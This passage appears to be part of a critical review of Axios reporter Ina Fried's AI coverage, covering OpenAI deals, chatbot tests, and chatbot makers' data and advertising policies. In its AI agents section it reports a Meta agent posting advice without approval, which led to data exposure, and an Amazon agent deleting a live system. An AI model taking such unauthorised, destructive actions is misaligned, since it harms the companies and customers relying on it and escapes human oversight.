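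Altman confirmed part of the story the same day, saying he had left Helion's board because the two companies were starting to explore working together "at significant scale", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He did not confirm the gigawatt figures there. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* credited Axios, noted that the report relied on a single person, and added that Altman had made the same move at the nuclear startup Oklo a year earlier. Altman had now given up a board seat over the potential conflict of interest that his 2024 answer did not address.

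#### The announcements

OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its AI video app, and other outlets also reported it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explained that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. Fried added information from a source, who told her that Disney's deal to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI was off and that no money had changed hands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal had consisted entirely of stock warrants, which helps explain why.

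Near the end of her article, Fried reported that Altman was handing oversight of safety and security to other executives so he could focus on raising capital and securing data centers. She credited this news, the article's most important for AI safety, to The Information. Neither this article nor the one about Helion mentions Axios's deal with OpenAI.

In the other announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a group of reporters that the company was restarting production of its H200 chips for China. Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) covered the same briefing. In Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026), Fried noted that Beijing still had to approve any sales and was pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Unlike Semafor's report, hers included Huang's response when Axios asked whether there were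 places AI shouldn't go. Huang named none, said there were many more places where AI needed to go, such as protection against cyberattacks, and called it "a little bit too arrogant" to scare people with science fiction. Fried linked the remark to Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for fully autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

#### AI agents

Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) described how the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents with few restrictions, had pushed Nvidia, Anthropic, Perplexity and others to release versions that businesses might trust. Fried contrasted the launches with two accidents. Meta confirmed to Axios that one of its in-house agents had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, exposing sensitive company and customer data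 to staff, though Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had looked at the data. At Amazon's cloud business, an agent with the wrong permissions deleted and recreated a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

The accidents are stronger evidence than the experts' warnings. An executive at the software company Harness said that the teams using AI most aggressively were having more security incidents, but Fried gave no figures. Another expert, as Fried told readers, runs a startup that helps companies manage their agents, so he benefits when customers worry about agents.

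#### Basketball brackets

In 2025 Fried tested several chatbots by asking them to fill out a March Madness bracket, in which fans try to predict every game of an American college basketball tournament. Most produced impossible matchups. For example, ChatGPT had San Diego beating Texas A&M in a round in which Texas A&M was playing Yale. Fried concluded in Axios' *Getting AI to pick your March Madness bracket* (2025) that generative AI wasn't ready to handle critical tasks alone.

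A year later, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produced plausible brackets, and Gemini fixed its one reported error when Fried pointed it out. In Axios' *AI is ready to help you fill out your March Madness bracket* (2026), she advised readers not to assume that AI still won't be able to do something in a few months because it can't do it today. The advice is good, but the comparison between the two years is loose. In 2026 she also told the chatbots to search the web, check for injuries and consider past upsets, so some of the improvement may have come from better instructions. She entered the picks by hand because she hesitated to give an agent her passwords.

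#### The size of the sample

These articles show that Fried does several kinds of reporting, but not how often she does each. They weren't a random selection, since Nvidia held its annual conference that week and the basketball tournaments come once a year. Even if they had been, one scoop in five articles would be compatible with a true share of scoops anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

### Testing other companies' claims

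Fried has also tested chatbots to check what companies say about them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a model that appeared to match American ones at a much lower training cost. For Axios' *How DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed in our hands-on test* (2025), Fried put the same questions to DeepSeek's app, to a version of its model hosted by the American company Perplexity, and to ChatGPT. All three suggested decent dinners for a family with conflicting diets and gave similar, nuanced answers about the origins of COVID-19. But when she asked what happened in China on June 4, 1989, DeepSeek's app refused to answer, while the other two described the Tiananmen Square crackdown.

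DeepSeek's model described the massacre or refused to, depending on where it was hosted, and this finding answered Fried's Davos question better than Altman had. Fried also warned that the DeepSeek app sends users' data to China, and advised Americans to use other versions. She did not test coding or mathematics, so her finding that DeepSeek had no significant edge applied only to everyday use. She also could not test the claim about training costs with a day of questions.

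Three weeks later she tested xAI's Grok 3. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had called it "based", meaning willing to tell the truth regardless of what others think, and had posted an excerpt in which Grok described The Information as "garbage". When Fried asked about The Information, Grok described it as a "solid source". Its answers also stated that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that diversity programs were not inherently racist. She found it more likely than its competitors to treat conspiracy theories as subjects of legitimate debate, but otherwise largely mainstream (Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025)).

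Fried warned that answers could vary between users and change over time, a necessary caution after one day of testing. Grok's high score on Anthropic's later evenhandedness test is consistent with her result, though Anthropic tested a newer model. Grok also generated sexualized images of women and minors without their consent, a more serious problem that had little to do with political opinions. WBUR (2026) interviewed Fried about it in January 2026.

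Axios has covered Microsoft and Apple in a similar way. Fried has reported on both companies since her years at CNET, although it is less certain that she wrote these articles. In November 2025 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", highly capable AI that would remain "subservient to humans". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) noted the risk that this approach would be more expensive or less efficient than competitors', and Suleyman agreed that it was difficult to manage. He also said that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves. That is hard to reconcile with keeping humans firmly in control, but Axios quoted no outside expert on this. It used the "Yes, but" label for Suleyman's statement that he rejected the idea of a race, which is closer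 to a company message than an objection.

The Apple coverage was tougher, because Axios could compare what Apple had promised with what it delivered. In June 2024 Apple showed its voice assistant, Siri, combining information from several apps to answer questions such as when a user's mother's flight would land. By March 2025 Apple had delayed the feature and taken down a video advertising it. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) said that Apple had delivered the nice extras, such as custom emoji, but not the part that made its plan compelling. It quoted the Apple commentator John Gruber, who accused the company of having "pitched a story that wasn't true".

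Apple finally previewed the new Siri at an event in June 2026, and Axios published a photograph Fried took there. *Apple debuts software updates amid Siri overhaul* (2026) noted that the first demonstrations largely followed the plan from two years earlier, and that Apple now relied on Google's Gemini models to help power Siri. Consumers would get a test version later in the year, but not at first in the European Union or China.

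## Personal data, young users and AI laws

Fried has covered technology companies' use of personal data in a series with three editions. The first, in 2019, covered the information that companies such as Google, Apple and Facebook collected about their customers. The second began on November 4, 2024, and covered what AI companies use to train their models. The third began in August 2026 and covers everything chatbot makers can do with what people tell their chatbots, besides training models. Masters of Scale credits Fried with all three, and she introduced the third to AI+ readers.

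### How the series works

AI companies rarely reveal where they get the text and images that train their models. But privacy laws, including California's and the European Union's, require them to explain what they do with their customers' data. Axios' *What AI knows about you*, which opened the 2024 edition, proposed using those explanations to learn about an otherwise secretive business. Axios would review each company's policies, question the company, and tell readers how to opt out.

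Under an opt-in policy, a company trains on a customer's data only if the customer agrees, while under an opt-out policy it trains on the data unless the customer objects. The default matters a lot because many customers never look for the setting.

On the 2026 podcast, Fried said she starts with a company's privacy policy, which she reads as a measure of "how much land they're grabbing", since a company may claim rights it never uses. She then describes realistic situations to the company and asks whether it could use the data in each one. This is a good way to find out what a company allows itself to do, but it can't show whether the company follows its own rules.

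### The 2024 findings

Meta claimed the right to use the most personal data. It could train its AI on anything users posted publicly on Facebook or Instagram and on their conversations with its chatbot, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). That included photos taken with its Ray-Ban glasses if the wearer asked the AI about them. Only users in Europe and Brazil could opt out. Users elsewhere could delete posts or chats, which Meta said it would then leave out of future training.

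Axios' *What Google's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Google did not train its main models on Gmail inboxes, location data or search queries, but that it typically did train on conversations with its chatbot, Gemini. The setting that allowed this was on by default for adults and off for users under 18, who could turn it on.

OpenAI did not train on business customers' data by default, while consumers, paying or not, could turn training off in their settings (Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024)). Consumers could also use temporary chats, which OpenAI did not train on and deleted after 30 days.

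Anthropic had the strictest policy of the four. According to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024), the company did not train on customers' conversations unless they gave permission, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. But it automatically scanned conversations for violations of its safety rules and could use flagged conversations to improve its abuse detection.

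The series clearly explained defaults and ways to opt out, but gave little information on how long companies kept the data. It included retention periods for Gemini conversations and ChatGPT's temporary chats, but not for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Claude or Meta AI.

### The 2026 edition

Fried said on the podcast that she had expected the 2024 edition to cover what people needed to know about AI and their data. Within months she decided that training was only part of the problem. A future chatbot might be better than any human at holding someone's attention, and it would already have information about that person's fears and insecurities.

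Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, which opened the new edition on August 17, 2026, also covers memory, personalized answers, recommended content and advertising. It reported on two recent announcements. OpenAI had introduced an optional feature called Computer History, which lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. Google had said it would train its AI on photos and other material that people upload through Search, unless they opt out.

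The article placed Apple and Meta at opposite ends of the range in how AI companies use personal data. Apple processes many AI requests on the user's own device and sends harder ones to servers that, it says, use the data only to answer the request. That protects privacy but limits how much Apple's AI can learn about a user. Meta says it can use conversations with its AI to personalize content and ads, though it excludes conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, politics and religion from ad targeting. Meta was also introducing Incognito Chat, which stores nothing and is one of the most private options.

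Fried concluded that the key question had become what a company can learn about people and do with that knowledge, rather than whether it trains on their prompts. The newer question did deserve more attention, but training was still an issue, since Google's new policy on Search uploads was about it.

The launch article doesn't give most companies' training defaults or any retention periods, so most of the current answers below come from the companies and from Fried's podcast interview.

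| Company | Question | 2024 edition | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Does it train on chats by default? | Not for businesses; consumers had to turn it off | Same; Fried says health chats in ChatGPT Health are excluded |
| OpenAI | How can users opt out? | Settings or temporary chats | Same |
| OpenAI | How long does it keep chats? | 30 days for temporary chats | Deleted chats go on a schedule for permanent deletion |
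| Anthropic | Does it train on chats by default? | No | Consumers must choose; Stanford describes training as the default |
| Anthropic | How can users opt out? | No need to, except when giving feedback | Privacy settings, at any time |
| Anthropic | How long does it keep chats? | No period given | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training |
| Google | Does it train on chats by default? | Yes for adults, no for minors | Google still lists AI models among its uses of Gemini data; Search uploads added |
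| Google | How can users opt out? | Gemini activity setting | Users can also opt out for Search uploads |
| Google | How long does it keep chats? | 18 months, adjustable to 3 or 36 | No period given at launch |
| Meta | Does it train on chats by default? | Yes | Meta also uses chats to personalize content and ads |
| Meta | How can users opt out? | Only in Europe and Brazil; others could delete chats | Incognito Chat is a private alternative |
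| Meta | How long does it keep chats? | No period given | Incognito chats are not stored; no period given for others |

Fried was less precise on the podcast than in print. She said paid ChatGPT subscribers could turn off training, which might suggest that free users cannot. She wrote in the 2024 article that both could, and OpenAI has since told consumers in general that they control this in their settings. She also said Meta could do whatever it wanted with a photo once a user had asked its AI about it, without mentioning the limits on ad targeting that she had described in her article.

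Opting out of training does not stop people from seeing the data. In October 2026, Google warned Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. Companies also do not entirely control how long they keep data. In the New York Times's copyright case, a court order forced OpenAI to depart from its usual deletion practices.

### Anthropic's new policy

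Anthropic made the biggest reversal since the 2024 edition. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, it announced that it would start training on the conversations of consumers who allowed it. The change covered the free, Pro and Max versions of Claude, including coding sessions, but not business, government or education customers, or developers who build on Claude. Anthropic said the data would make its models more capable and improve its detection of scams and other abuse.

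Existing users had until October 8 to decide whether Anthropic could train on their conversations. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude, though they could change their choice later. Anthropic would keep new or resumed conversations for five years if users allowed training and 30 days if they refused. It would not train on conversations users deleted, and it said it would filter or obscure sensitive data. Anthropic says it separates conversations from the user's ID before using them.

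Anthropic presented all this as giving users a choice. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, called it a "quiet change" that made training the default. "Quiet" is a little unfair, since Anthropic published an announcement and showed every user a notice. But the default matters more to someone who clicks through such notices without reading them, as Fried admits she usually does.

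The 2024 article was accurate when Axios published it, but within nine months it no longer described Claude well. Neither the 2026 launch article nor Fried's podcast answer about Anthropic mentioned the change. Her answer was about advertising, which Anthropic has promised to keep out of Claude.

### Advertising

Advertising is the main reason Fried worries about the personal information chatbots hold. She argued on the podcast that a chatbot with ads serves advertisers as well as users, and that its maker earns more if people stay longer and the ads persuade them. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, made a similar point in the launch article, saying that without strong privacy protections, "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to resist."

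Fortune had reported on the same danger ten months earlier. In *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, Roytburg (2025) cited an expert who thought the next step would be to design bots that keep people talking.

OpenAI began testing ads with some American users in February 2026. It told Axios that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics, and that it would not show them to users it predicted were under 18 (Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). By August it had extended the ads to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only people on the free version or the cheapest subscription, Go, see them.

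These promises cover what the answers contain, but Fried's concern is partly about how long the conversation lasts. The promises also don't rule out using personal data. OpenAI says it may use a user's memories and recent chats to choose an ad if both memory and ad personalization are on. Those settings are separate from the one for training, so a user who has turned off training may still get ads based on past conversations.

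Fried is less convincing when she treats the absence of ads as a sign that an assistant works only for its user. A company that earns its money from subscriptions also wants customers to come back and can also benefit from knowing them well. She did note that Anthropic's promise isn't legally binding and that policies, chief executives and finances change.

The August 17 issue of AI+ discussed OpenAI's data practices without mentioning Axios's licensing deal with the company. The 2024 articles came out before Axios announced that deal.

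### The Stanford study

An academic study published between the two editions can be used to check the series. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to find out whether the companies trained on chats, what personal data they collected for it, and what choices users had. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find other documents that users would encounter there. They classified the contents of the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law.

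They found that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept the data indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out. Companies might also train on uploaded files and on sensitive information, such as health details. The policies often lacked essential information, and a reader had to consult at least six policies to fully understand OpenAI's practices.

The study supports what Axios reported about Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its result for Anthropic is harder to reconcile with Axios's reporting. Axios found in December 2024 that Anthropic did not train by default, and the company had not yet announced its new policy in May 2025. The paper appeared in September, after the announcement, so the result may reflect the new policy. "All six" describes the industry better after Anthropic's change than before it.

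King and colleagues worked more systematically than Axios and paid more attention to indefinite storage and to children. Fried, however, can ask a company what an unclear sentence means. But both relied on what companies say about themselves, so their agreement is not independent evidence of what happens to the data.

King gave Stanford HAI a hypothetical example of how an innocent question could have consequences. Someone asks a chatbot for heart-friendly recipes, the company's systems classify that person as having a health problem, and ads for medication follow. The information might eventually reach an insurer. OpenAI's and Meta's rules on health and advertising are meant to prevent parts of this, but the example shows why such rules are hard to apply. OpenAI considers a grocery delivery ad suitable after a request for recipes, but such a request can reveal an illness without mentioning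 one.

### Young users

King and colleagues found that four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in their training data. According to Stanford HAI, Google would train on teenagers' data if they opted in, Microsoft collected minors' data but said it did not use it to build language models, and Anthropic barred users under 18 but did not require proof of age. OpenAI's promise not to show ads to minors has a similar weakness, because it depends on correctly predicting which users are minors.

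Fried interviewed Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Hollywood executive, at Axios' AI+ Summit in New York on June 4, 2025. Katzenberg said that children's "unsupervised, unparented" access to technology "is destroying a generation". He said a parent could sit across the table from a teenager without knowing who the teenager was with or what they were doing.

Katzenberg has invested in Aura, a digital security company that had recently launched an AI tool for parents, and Axios disclosed this in its account of the interview. But Axios also wrote, in its own voice, that the tool helps parents analyze children's behavior online "without actually spying on their messages", which is what Aura would want customers to believe. It stated that research had found screen time to be a key cause of the youth mental health crisis, but didn't name a study. It also quoted no child psychologist, privacy expert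 or teenager who could help readers judge whether Katzenberg was right.

Fried was more careful in her own remarks on the 2026 podcast. She worried that chatbots designed to hold attention could lead to addiction or unhealthy companionship, especially among teenagers, children and people with mental health problems, though she thought healthy companionship with AI was possible. She described an AI toy that children had become attached to, which stopped working overnight when its maker went out of business. She said she largely avoids Meta's AI, partly out of concern for other people's children. If she photographs someone else's child with her Meta glasses and asks the AI about a plant in the background, Meta receives the whole picture, and she doesn't think she has the right to agree to that on the child's behalf.

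### State and federal law

At the same summit, Fried interviewed New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The House of Representatives had just passed a spending bill with a provision that would have barred states and cities from regulating AI for the next ten years. Hochul said "We have to stop this" and suggested that the provision endangered New York's 2024 law limiting the algorithms that social media companies use on teenagers. She also mocked lawmakers who said they had voted for the bill without noticing the provision, advising them to "just ask ChatGPT".

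Axios's account of the interview included no defense of the ban. The ban's supporters argued that companies could not cope with different rules in every state, a serious argument that Hochul did not have to answer in print. Fried did not take a side in the item, but it in effect favored Hochul's side because it quoted only her. The interviews with Katzenberg and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt in the same issue were just as one-sided, and none of the three had a "Yes, but". The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

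On privacy, Fried said on the podcast that she "would like some laws at the baseline" and wanted regulations to set "outer limits" on what companies can do. She also hopes that customers will reward companies that protect privacy. That hope has some support, since Adobe promised in writing not to train its AI on business customers' data after changes to its terms of service caused an uproar. But Fried thinks that most people will give up their privacy for "three magic beans", which supports passing laws more than relying on consumer choice.

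When King and colleagues wrote in 2025, the United States had no comprehensive federal consumer privacy law, though California and 19 other states had their own. In August 2026, Fried still found that few rules directly governed how chatbots use personal information to influence people. The Federal Trade Commission can require companies to follow the privacy policies they publish. This gives users some protection if a company breaks its policy, but much less if it announces new terms, as Anthropic did.

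### Jobs

Hochul also told Fried that AI could "increase productivity dramatically" without replacing workers, giving better service at the Department of Motor Vehicles as an example. She did not explain what would keep the state, or a private employer, from using the same gains to employ fewer people, and Axios's account includes no follow-up question about it.

Gordon-Levitt was more pessimistic. He told Fried that the people whose work trains AI models own "0% of the economic value", and warned that humans could end up with no financial reason to create anything. He wanted large companies to change this, and suggested that YouTube could set a standard by protecting creators instead of training AI on their work without payment. But Axios had reported in November 2024 that YouTube had confirmed using uploaded videos to develop AI products in a blog post earlier that year.

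May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Fried how far automation had gone in software: "We're using agents to build agents." Habib sells such agents, so she had an interest in making them sound capable, and her remark doesn't show how many programmers her customers still need.
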